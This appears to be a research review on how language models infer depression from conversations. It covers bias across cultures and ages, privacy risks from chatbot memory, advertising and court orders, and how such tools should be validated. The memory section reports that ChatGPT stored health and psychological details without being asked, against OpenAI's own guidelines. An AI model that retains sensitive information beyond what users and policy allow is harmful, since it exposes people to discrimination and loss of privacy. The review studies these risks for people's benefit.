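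Sakai and colleagues tested whether five models reproduce this pattern by asking them to choose the symptoms of, for example, a Japanese or an American person with depression. In English, the choices matched the clinical pattern in only three of 30 test settings. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi improved the match in half of the settings but made it worse with GPT-4o.

This tests general knowledge, and a model that scores well could still judge people badly. For example, a model that assumed every Japanese user had physical symptoms could misread one who says plainly that she feels worthless. A more useful test would measure whether models recognise depression when a person describes it through headaches and fatigue.

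Some signs of depression carry over between languages. *This and that in depression* found that in most of the seven languages it studied, people with depression were more likely to choose words like "this" over words like "that" for painful or sad things. The patterns in Russian, Chinese and Filipino differed most from the others. Even the word "depression" can be a problem, since many South Asian languages have no direct equivalent, as *Language-related eligibility criteria in UK randomised trials* points out. Yet most research with language models uses English data, according to *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

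### Older people, adolescents and autistic people

For older people, the evidence consists mainly of warning signs, such as the possible over-reading of "erm" in the Scottish recordings. The study of young adults' stories also cautions that its findings may not apply later in life. Depression is less common in old age, so even if a model were equally accurate at all ages, a larger share of its alarms would be false among older users.

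Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* describes tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and a Stanford laboratory, in which chatbots missed warning signs and performed much worse in longer conversations. Risks to adults are also easy to miss in long conversations, so these results do not show that chatbots misread teenagers more often. But mistakes may matter more for teenagers, because those whom a misreading could harm most may also rely on chatbots most. In a study of 3,843 adolescents in the review by Diel and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

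Language models could misread autistic people in both directions. Some autistic people describe severe distress in a flat, factual way, which a model that relies on emotional language might classify as calm. Others write bluntly when nothing is wrong, which a model might classify as distress. This prediction is based on how the models work, not on a measured error rate, and none of the 30 simulated users in the *Nature Medicine* audit was autistic.

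### Do clinicians make fewer mistakes?

Clinicians also miss depression, and more often in some groups than in others. *The association of language barrier and depression* covers 889,205 people newly admitted to American nursing homes. Moderate or severe depressive symptoms were most common among Spanish-speaking Latinos, at 17.5%, compared with 15.6% among White English speakers. Yet Latinos were less likely than White residents to have a depression diagnosis, and Spanish-speaking Latinos were less likely to have one than English-speaking Latinos.

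The British study *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* found a much larger gap, but it is harder to interpret. The study combined medical records with self-reports and identified a history of depression in 24.1% of White participants and 15.1% of Black participants. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in depression or who volunteers for research. Clinicians' training matters too. Sakai and colleagues cite research in which Indian psychiatrists prioritized pain and poor sleep, while American psychiatrists prioritized pessimism and other thoughts and feelings.

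Direct comparisons between models and people are scarcer and mostly concern narrow tasks. Hur and colleagues found that AI tools predicted changes in depression as well as human raters did. In the *Nature Medicine* audit, 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual replies were. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the automated judge's. The judge was therefore about as good as another clinician, but the clinicians agreed little with one another. The Brown study does not report how often human counsellors would have broken the same rules.

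Models can also reproduce human prejudice. In another study that Sakai and colleagues summarise, four models gave mostly the same diagnoses whatever a patient's race, but often changed their treatment recommendations when the patient was described as African American.

Even if a model and a clinician were wrong equally often, the consequences would differ. A clinician can notice a puzzled look and ask another question, and a patient can go to someone else. A popular chatbot may repeat the same misjudgement with millions of people. But researchers can give a model the same message in two dialects thousands of times, look for bias, and check whether an update has removed it, which is much harder with a clinician.

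## What happens to psychological information once it is inferred?

A correct inference can do as much harm as a wrong one if it reaches the wrong person. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how to get through the school day on three hours' sleep, and the system correctly infers that she is depressed. If her employer found out and passed her over for promotion, the accuracy of the inference would not lessen the harm. A colleague wrongly labelled as depressed could at least truthfully deny it. More accurate models would give bad advice less often, but they would also be more useful to anyone who wanted to discriminate.

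The teacher disclosed that she slept poorly, and the system inferred that she was depressed. People have some control over what they disclose but much less over what a model infers, because few can guess which details it will use as evidence.

Facts that people disclose freely can still harm them in another setting. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that breaking those norms violates their privacy. A patient who describes panic attacks to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's boss. The norms for chatbots are less settled, and the same company may run the chatbot, its memory of past conversations and the advertising.

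### How much can one conversation reveal?

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a person's profile a model could recover from a single conversation. The study used 240 profiles from a nationally representative US health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to write casually and treat personal details as private. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, severity of depression and past counselling, with up to three guesses for each.

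On average, the model found evidence for nine of the 21 attributes, or 43%. For those attributes, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The main result is therefore that one conversation exposed 33% of a profile counting only first guesses, or 41% counting any correct guess. The simulated user wrote only about 12 messages in a typical conversation. The model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%.

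The last two figures are based on three guesses, which makes them look more impressive than they are. One of the six attributes, the level of distress on the K6 questionnaire, has only three levels in the study, so three different guesses always include the right one. But the broader finding does not depend on this flaw, because the model's first guess about current or past mental health conditions was right in 92.5% of all conversations.

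It is harder to tell how much of this the model inferred from indirect clues, because Wang and colleagues count an attribute as disclosed whenever the model finds evidence for it, whether the user stated it or only hinted at it. Someone who writes "my therapist thinks I should rest", for example, has almost said outright that they are in counselling. The study therefore measures how much a conversation reveals in total, but not how much users reveal unintentionally. It also doesn't compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer, which could do well on questions such as whether someone is in counselling.

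### What synthetic users leave uncertain

It makes sense to start with a simulation, because a similar study of real people would need both their private conversations and their full health profiles. To check how realistic the simulation was, Wang and colleagues ran the same inference on transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for almost the same number of attributes in the synthetic conversations (9.03) as in the real ones (9.11), but the kinds of information were very different.

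| Attribute | Synthetic conversations with evidence | Real sessions with evidence | First guess correct (synthetic only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% | 95% |
| Level of distress (K6) | 96% | 48% | 65% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% | 73% |
| Age | 47% | 88% | 87% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% | 100% |

Claude evidently talked about symptoms more than real clients do, and revealed less about the person it was playing. If the model's first guesses were as accurate for real people, and each subject came up as often as in the counselling sessions, it would correctly infer mental health conditions in about 55% of conversations instead of 92.5%, and age in about 76% instead of 41%. The real figures could differ from these estimates, because people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a counsellor, or the reverse. The counselling transcripts came without client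 profiles, so nobody could check the model's guesses about real clients.

Exposure was almost the same for people with low, moderate and serious distress (40 to 41% with three guesses), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk is not concentrated among the most distressed. This result may also come from the instructions, because the prompt told every simulated user that they were going through a difficult period and had not been feeling like themselves. A real person with little distress might have asked about something unrelated to how they felt, such as a recipe.

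### What ChatGPT stored in its memory

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined what ChatGPT kept from 179,057 real conversations, donated for research by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Llama model classified 21% of the conversations as containing personal health data.

This category is very broad. In nearly two-thirds of these conversations, the main disclosure was either an age, gender or job given as background to a health question, or a habit such as diet, exercise or sleep. Stigmatised conditions, a group covering mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and drug use, accounted for 8% of the category, or about 1.7% of all conversations. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it probably counted some questions about friends and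 relatives.

The audit also covered 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users. Over 95% came from messages that contained no request to remember anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same share, 96%, in 2,050 entries from a separate group of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but probably not enough to change the result. Users could review and delete entries, but when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always notify them when it saved something.

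Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. One entry recorded that the user had been "feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family", and another described a fear of failure. Most were less intimate, because the researchers' definition includes preferences, goals and plans. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in only 14%, or roughly 150 entries. Under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT was not supposed to store health information unless asked, yet about 35% of participants had some in memory. The 35% is approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels for personal and sensitive data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time.

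These memories mostly recorded what people had said. A GPT-4o judge rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's messages and 14% as reasonable inferences. It rated the other 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, in some cases because it lacked access to a file the user had uploaded. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. A similar inference about someone's mental health, based on a question about antidepressants, would be much more consequential.

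Memory can also help users. A widow, for example, does not have to explain her loss again each time she wants to talk. OpenAI relies on stored notes in its attempt to recognise danger across separate conversations.

### Did memory turn passing symptoms into lasting traits?

Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT's memory turned temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. This would be a serious form of the confusion between states and traits. But they base their conclusion on a few examples and did not measure how often this happened.

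One memory entry records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". It has no date, so it could still describe the user as ill long after the cough had gone. Another records that a farmer attends a rehabilitation programme for severe depression. To protect privacy, the researchers replaced identifying details and did not print the conversations behind the entries, so readers cannot tell whether the farmer had reported a diagnosis or only a bad month.

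The audit's overall figures do not support the conclusion either. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share for stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. The share of high-risk material was 3.6% in both. These figures do not rule out the problem, because a symptom mentioned in conversation may have been stored in memory as a diagnosis and so counted in a different category. The researchers' data link each memory entry to the conversation that produced it, so they could test this by comparing the two.

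Even the share of memory entries that contained health information is uncertain. The Llama model put 41% of entries in a health category, but gave 82% of all entries a risk score meant for entries with no personal health data. The two figures cannot both be right, and many of the entries it labelled as health disclosures may have recorded only someone's age or job.

OpenAI has since changed the system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. A similar update could turn "has a cough" into "had a cough in May", which would fix part of the problem. But the new memory also includes inferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that the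 summary it shows users may omit some of them. Zaman and Hoque add that the data users can download no longer seems to contain memory entries, so researchers may be unable to repeat either audit on the new system.

### Why removing names is not enough

Companies and researchers often remove names and other identifying details before sharing conversations. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much personal information can still be inferred. They took conversations from 1,057 people, removed messages in which users directly stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and had a Llama model infer each person's age group, gender and country from the rest.

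The F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The country result is partly unsurprising, because many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese and the filter did not remove clues such as local currencies.

The model was right mainly about people who fitted its assumptions. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of men but only 50% of women. It placed about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American and modern interests as a sign of being young. These may not be the real reasons for its guesses, but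 they fit the pattern of errors.

A language model could therefore easily profile a young male programmer in India, but it might mistake a female programmer in Lahore for an American man. The mistake could protect her from someone trying to identify her, but a chatbot that relied on the same inference in a crisis could give her an American helpline number.

The study did not test psychological inference, but the logs contain plenty of material for it. About 4% of the 1.24 million messages mainly revealed something about the user's mood, personality or state of mind, eight times as many as revealed a mental health condition. Search histories are also revealing. For 212 Indian participants who also shared their Google and YouTube histories, searches were better for inferring gender, religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better for inferring age, education and voting preference.

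Inferred attributes can identify a person when they are combined. In the most revealing conversation that Wang and colleagues generated, GPT-5.4 correctly inferred 15 attributes, though it needed more than one guess for four of them. Together, the 15 attributes describe a married 43-year-old mother who treats patients in a hospital, has anxiety and depression, and had counselling within the past year. Her colleagues might recognise her from this description without being told her name.

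### What the company and its advertisers can use

The company that runs a chatbot has the most direct access to the conversations. OpenAI uses its users' conversations to write replies and build memory, and its staff read some of the most disturbing ones. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks privacy policies, the US policy in force since September 2026 also allows OpenAI to train models on conversations unless the user opts out. OpenAI estimates whether users are under 18, partly from the topics they discuss, which is a documented case of a provider inferring a personal attribute from conversation.

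OpenAI announced the first ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the Free and Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By August it had extended them to other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses ads partly by the subject of the current conversation, and can also use past chats and memory if personalisation is on. Ads may not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Advertisers receive totals such as the number of clicks, but no chats, memories or names.

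These rules restrict where ads appear, but they do not rule out using a conversation about panic attacks to choose an ad shown beside a recipe the next day. Users can prevent this by turning off personalisation. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that in the European Union, personalised ads require consent, while generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device.

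Advertisers could still learn something indirectly. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers can target topics of conversation or upload lists of people they want to reach. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users for such a list and does not reveal who matched. But if a letting agency aims an ad at conversations about divorce, and someone clicks on it and leaves an email address, the agency can guess why they are moving, even though OpenAI has not shared the conversation. This risk is plausible, but neither OpenAI's pages nor the 404 Media tests document a case of it.

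The rules may also change. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI now accepts some health advertisers and changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a campaign in February with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to the blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy*. This is a public commitment, but Anthropic could abandon it more easily than it could a contract.

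### Courts, police and family

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. ConductAtlas lists exceptions for legal obligations, security and abuse prevention, and users cannot withdraw chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and used for training.

A court can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. In January 2026, another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, according to Hidden Layer's *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. OpenAI opposed the newspaper's demands and said only a small legal and security team could see the preserved chats.

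The case is about copyright, but a sample that large will include much private distress. If the sample resembled the donated conversations, about 350,000 of its conversations would have a stigmatised condition as their main health disclosure. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing names would still leave clues to some users' identities.

Police can obtain conversations about a particular person. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The emergency exception could save someone who is about to attempt suicide, but it also means that users cannot expect complete confidentiality when they describe a crisis.

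Relatives may learn what a model has inferred by design, as when ChatGPT alerts the parents of a teenager who seems to be in danger, or by accident. Zaman and Hoque mention shared family devices as a risk. A husband who uses his wife's account to plan a weekend away might get a reply adjusted for her panic attacks. For someone with an abusive partner, this could be more dangerous than disclosure to an advertiser.

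### Employers and insurers

Employers and insurers have reasons to want psychological profiles, since depression can affect attendance and medical costs. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferences from chatbot conversations to decide who gets credit, jobs or housing, but they did not study whether any company does so. Wang and colleagues also name discrimination as a possible consequence but did not measure it.

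These uses therefore remain a fear, with no known cases. That is only slightly reassuring, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason and would have little chance of tracing it to a chatbot. An employer also would not need the chatbot company's help, since anyone with a copy of someone's conversations could run them through their own model, as the researchers did.

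## What validation would these uses require?

A tool that infers depression from conversation needs several kinds of evidence, because it can pass an early test and fail a later one. Most published research covers only the early tests. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing data, and only seven collected new data or had people use a model live.

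### Purpose, reliability and validity

Validation starts with stating what the tool estimates, in whom, and how the result will be used. "Detects depression" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the tool estimates whether English-speaking adults who use a sleep app currently have major depression, so that the app can offer them the PHQ-9. That claim determines whom to recruit and which reference standard to use. The results would not apply to teenagers or to an employer trying to predict sick leave. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a guide to testing mental health chatbots from the Coalition for Health AI, likewise warns developers not to use an instrument in a new context without validating it again.

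A clear purpose does not make the scores steady, so the developers also need to test reliability. They should score the same conversations several times with the settings that users will get. Loweimi and colleagues kept the models' normal randomness switched on for this reason. The intraclass correlation (ICC) they used is easier to judge in points. About 95% of the differences between two runs fall within

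1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − ICC)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. If the SD is 5 points, an ICC of 0.95 means that two runs on the same person will usually be within about 3 points of each other. With an ICC of 0.36, the lowest in that study, they could be 11 points apart on a 21-point scale.

A chatbot might respond well to "I want to die" but badly to "I don't want to be here any more". To test for this, CHAI recommends writing groups of crisis messages that mean the same thing and measuring how much the safety of the replies varies within each group.

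The next step is to compare the scores with a reference standard. For an inferred diagnosis, this is a clinical interview, and for a questionnaire given by a chatbot, it is the questionnaire's ordinary form. Golden and Aboujaoude's *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* points out that researchers tested the PHQ-9 with fixed wording and a fixed order, and that a chatbot that rephrases the questions may change the answers. They would treat such scores as provisional until studies show that the two formats are equivalent.

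The HopeBot trial is a start toward this validation. Another study, covered in the review by Morales Gil and colleagues, gave 200 people ChatGPT-generated versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Agreement with the originals was good, at 0.80 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety. But the best cut-off on the generated anxiety form was 6.5, while clinics usually use 8 or 10 on the original, so the two forms may need different thresholds.

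The comparison also has to show that the tool measures more than general distress. Suppose a model's depression score has a correlation of 0.50 with a depression questionnaire, which looks respectable. The same score has a correlation of 0.60 with an anxiety questionnaire, and the two questionnaires have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The partial correlation gives the link with depression that remains after removing what anxiety explains:

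(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.75²)] ≈ 0.09

Almost nothing specific to depression is left. Researchers can discover this only if they give participants both questionnaires. It also helps to recruit people who are anxious, grieving or in pain but not depressed.

### Accuracy in new people

Researchers need a prospective study to find out how many people a tool would miss when it gives a yes-or-no result, because a correlation does not show this. They fix the model, the prompt and the threshold, then recruit people from the intended population and assess each person with both the tool and a diagnostic interview.

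Fixing the threshold before testing prevents a common way of overstating accuracy. In the study of 51 interviews about social anxiety, the questionnaire's cut-off was 25, but GPT-4's estimates worked best with a cut-off of 18. Choosing 18 after seeing the results partly fits the threshold to the quirks of those 51 people, and only testing it on new participants can show whether it works.

The interviewers must not know the model's result, because they might probe harder if they know it flagged someone. They should also avoid basing the diagnosis on the text the model reads, as the psychiatrist in the diary study sometimes did.

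Averages from earlier research are a poor substitute for such a study. Leung and colleagues pooled results on depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk, and estimated GPT-4's average sensitivity at 83%. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 2% to 100%. The mixture of conditions explains some of that spread, but a developer could not use the 83% to predict how GPT-4 would perform in a particular app.

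### How many people does a study need?

The number depends on how precisely researchers want to know the sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, they need roughly

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / d²

people with the condition. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. If 5% of users have depression, finding 246 of them means interviewing about 4,900 people.

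Few studies come close to including enough people with depression to estimate sensitivity precisely. The SCID benchmark by Zhu and colleagues included only 81 people with major depression, so a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Even the original PHQ-9 study included only 41, so its reported sensitivity of 88% has a margin of about ten points.

Researchers would need only about 820 people if they recruited at a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, but these patients may be more severely ill and more willing to talk about it than the users of a sleep app. Interviewing only the people whom the tool flags would take even less work, but researchers could not then measure sensitivity, because they would not interview anyone whose depression the tool missed.

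Measuring accuracy within subgroups requires a much larger study. To measure sensitivity to within five points in a group that makes up a tenth of users, a study would have to recruit about 49,000 people, or deliberately recruit more from that group. Even with 246 depressed people in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity between them is about seven points. A small study can therefore make a tool look fair by failing to detect a gap.

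CHAI includes a test that needs fewer resources and detects one kind of bias. Researchers give a model three versions of the same psychiatric case: one that doesn't mention race, one with a name that suggests a race, and one that states the race. Clinicians rate how much the output changes, from 0 for hardly at all to 3 for a racist response. The test detects a model that reacts to a name or a stated race, but it would miss one that fails to recognise how some groups talk about distress, because the wording of the case otherwise stays the same.

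### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, about one in five people to whom it gives a 20% chance of depression should have it. Sensitivity and specificity can be high even when calibration is poor, because they depend only on who scores above the threshold. The AUC can also be high, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability from a calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged, but the model would then report 30% for someone whose real chance was 60%.

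Calibration can also fail when developers move a tool to a new setting. Suppose they calibrate a model at a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, and after one conversation it reports a 50% chance of depression. The conversation has raised the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. Among general users, 5% of whom are depressed, the same conversation would raise the odds from 1:19 to 7:57, a probability of about 11%. Unless the developers adjust the model, it will still report 50%.

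To check calibration, researchers group people by their predicted probability and count how many in each group have the condition. The groups must be large, because chance could produce 12 to 28 cases among 100 people with a true risk of 20%. The model must also give probabilities, rather than the yes-or-no answers in the SCID benchmark. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* lists calibrating severity judgements among the problems developers still need to solve.

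### Do people who are screened fare better?

An accurate and well-calibrated tool may still not help anyone. People may ignore the result, fail to get an appointment or already know that they are depressed. Health authorities disagree about whether to screen for depression even with the PHQ-9, whose accuracy researchers have studied for decades, so better accuracy alone is unlikely to settle whether chatbots should be used for screening.

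The most direct test is a trial that randomly assigns people to screening or no screening and compares everyone in both groups some months later. Such a trial would have to be very large because most participants have nothing to gain from screening. Suppose screening 1,000 users leads 20 depressed people to start treatment they wouldn't otherwise have had, and treatment lowers their PHQ-9 scores by five points. The average for all 1,000 falls by only 0.1 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 6, the trial would need about 56,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

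A more practical trial would score everyone first and then randomly assign only the flagged people to a follow-up or to usual care. If the tool flags 158 of every 1,000 users, as in the earlier example with 88% sensitivity and specificity, the same benefit averages 0.63 points among those flagged. The trial would need about 1,400 flagged people in each group, which means screening roughly 18,000 users. Anyone in immediate danger would have to get help whichever group they were in. This design cannot detect harm to people whom the tool wrongly reassured, because it follows only flagged people.

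### Monitoring after release

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If researchers see no case of it among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So if a trial of 1,000 users has no serious incidents, there could still be about 3,000 among a million users.

Monitoring can also catch changes after the trial ends. If the share of users a tool flags doubles in a month, either the users or the model may have changed. Offering a clinical interview to a small random sample of users, including some the tool did not flag, would help determine which. Users and their families also need an easy way to report harm, because a company's logs don't show what someone did after closing the app.

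Existing frameworks give this stage little attention. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks for evaluating mental health chatbots, including their own. None includes a system for tracking harmful events after release, and there is no report that people with experience of mental illness helped write the criteria for any of them. Any framework that has been tested was tested only by its creators. They propose a common framework, kept up to date by an international consortium, which might reduce duplication but would not by itself supply the missing evidence.

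CHAI's guide covers use after release and recommends repeating many of its tests, but several have no pass mark, so a company has to choose its own. CHAI also advises against applying measures of recovery to the whole range of wellness apps, because products that have never run an outcome study could use them to make unsupported claims.

### What should a study report?

Three reporting standards cover most of this research. They list what researchers should disclose, so a study can follow one perfectly and still find that a tool works badly. The natural choice for a study of screening accuracy is STARD-AI, published by Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

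TRIPOD-LLM applies to health research with language models more generally. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the intended users, the degree of human oversight, the model's version, the prompts and how they chose any threshold. If a company runs the model on its own servers, researchers should also report the date they used it. The main checklist has no separate item on calibration, so a study could satisfy it without checking whether the model's probabilities were right.

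CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to define what counts as a correct answer, justify the sample size, report harmful replies and state whether the assessors knew which chatbot they were rating. CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, which have their own standards. A chatbot that infers depression and then advises the user would need a study of each function, and probably more than one checklist.

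These requirements cover basic details that earlier studies often left out. Huo and colleagues started from a review of 137 chatbot studies, fewer than 40% of which reported details such as the date of the test. According to *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, 99.3% of the studies did not give enough information to identify the model's version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 20 of 74 reports of randomised trials included the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every reply.

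### Why an update can undo earlier validation

A validation study tests a particular combination of model, prompt, settings and, for voice chatbots, speech-recognition software. Changing any of these can change the scores. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice about vitamin D, notes that the same chatbot name can refer to different models over time. Users may therefore not know that the model has changed.

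An update that improves a language model in general can make a screening tool built on it worse. Suppose the tool flags anyone who scores 10 or higher, and the new version ranks people slightly more accurately but scores everyone two points higher. People who used to score 8 or 9 will now be flagged, and many of those new flags will be false. If scores dropped instead, the tool would miss people the old version had caught.

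Repeating every study after every update would be impractical and usually unnecessary. Developers can instead keep a private set of conversations with known diagnoses and run the old and new versions on it. This comparison is more precise than two separate studies because it tests both versions on the same people. Suppose the set includes 246 people with depression, and the new version misses five the old one caught but catches five the old one missed. Sensitivity is unchanged, and the margin of error for the difference is about 2.5 percentage points.

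This check is probably enough for a minor update if the update moves very few people across the threshold and the results are similar in each subgroup. If the scores have shifted but the ranking has not, the developers can reset the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another. A new purpose, a new population, or a new model that gives substantially different results requires another prospective study.

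Stored conversations are much less useful for validating a new version of a chatbot when the chatbot also leads the interview. The new version may ask different questions, and the old transcripts cannot show how people would have answered them. Developers then need new conversations with at least a modest sample of real users.

Developers could also train models on test materials if these were public, so Vowels and colleagues keep those for K-Bench private. But this means outsiders cannot fully repeat the test. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and some examples, and let an independent group hold the rest.

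### What simulated patients and automated graders can establish

Simulations make frequent retesting affordable and let developers test a chatbot in a dangerous situation hundreds of times without putting anyone at risk. *VERA-MH* (Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one such simulation gives valid and reliable results for suicide risk. The system, from the company Spring Health, checks whether a chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, communicates supportively and stays within safe limits. Its code is public, and CHAI suggests that employers and health plans ask for a product's score before buying it.

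A bad score on such a test is a good reason to delay a release, but a good score is harder to interpret. According to Vowels and colleagues, *VERA-MH* uses 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns. If a chatbot made no dangerous mistakes in any of them, its true failure rate with similar patients could still be about 3%. The rate with real people could be higher or lower, since they may be vaguer, angrier or less consistent than a model playing a patient.

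Simulated patients are even less suitable for measuring diagnostic accuracy. When a model is prompted to play a patient with depression, it will tend to express the textbook symptoms. Another model that knows the textbook descriptions can recognise these symptoms, even if it would miss depression in real patients.

Automated graders are useful where clinicians agree on what makes a good reply and the grader's ratings match theirs on replies of varying quality. They can apply the same standard to far more conversations than clinicians could read. But a grader may miss the same problems as the model it grades, so clinicians should keep checking a random sample, including replies the grader passed. Where clinicians disagree, as they often do about the severity of a risk, a grader can only reproduce one view of the right answer.

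Human experts can also judge a chatbot too favorably. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* warns that a chatbot can sound therapeutic without delivering the treatment properly. If an app offers a particular therapy, experts should therefore check whether it carries out that therapy's steps, as they do when assessing trainee therapists.

### How much evidence is enough?

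The obvious objection is that this validation takes years, and people need help now. Morales Gil and colleagues report that over half of people with symptoms of a mental disorder do not get a timely assessment. The average wait for a first psychiatric appointment can exceed 60 days in many European health systems, and in poorer countries up to 85% of people who need care get none. In *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues argue that millions of people already use these tools, so mental health professions need practical ways to evaluate them now.

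Strict validation requirements could also backfire. If a purpose-built app has to spend three years in trials while ChatGPT remains available, people may use ChatGPT instead. By the time a long trial ends, the model it tested may also be obsolete.

These are good arguments against requiring every kind of evidence for every use, but they do not show that an untested tool is better than nothing. Someone without a doctor has nobody to correct a false reassurance. Screening also does not add appointments, so where therapists are scarce, a tool whose flags are mostly wrong would make people who are ill wait longer. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine unsupervised use, particularly for diagnosis, risk assessment, crisis response or therapy.

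Services can also gather evidence without keeping people waiting. If a service can only introduce a tool gradually, it can randomly choose which clinics get it first and compare them with the others. People on a waiting list could take part in a trial without giving up their place.

The most convincing answer is to require stronger evidence for uses where a mistake could do more harm. The table shows one way to set these requirements.

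| What the tool does | Likely harm from a mistake | Evidence needed before wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the PHQ-9 to anyone who wants it | A misleading score | Agreement with the ordinary form, and tests of its replies to answers about self-harm |
| Softens its tone when someone seems upset | An unhelpful or patronising reply | Reliability, tests with real users and checks for bias |
| Tells someone they may be depressed | Needless worry or false reassurance | A prospective accuracy study, calibration and results by subgroup |
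| Decides who gets care, or alerts relatives or the police | Lost treatment, or exposure to an abusive relative | All of the above, a trial of the whole procedure and close monitoring |

A tool that meets the lighter requirements for one use can shift to another that requires more evidence. A chatbot that uses its estimate of a person's mental state only to soften its tone may store that estimate in memory, and a later version may use it to suggest a diagnosis. The developers would then need the stronger evidence required for diagnosis, even if the model and its scores had not changed.

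General chatbots are the hardest to validate because their makers never chose a single purpose or population. They cannot run a trial for every use of a chatbot like ChatGPT, but they can test its responses to foreseeable crises before each release and study how distressed users fare afterwards. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit the 4,900 people in the sample-size example far more easily than a small company or a university.

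## What safeguards can be built into the product?

Developers can limit the damage from a wrong inference even before anyone has measured how often the model makes one. The damage depends largely on whether the chatbot asks the user about the inference, what it stores and whom it alerts.

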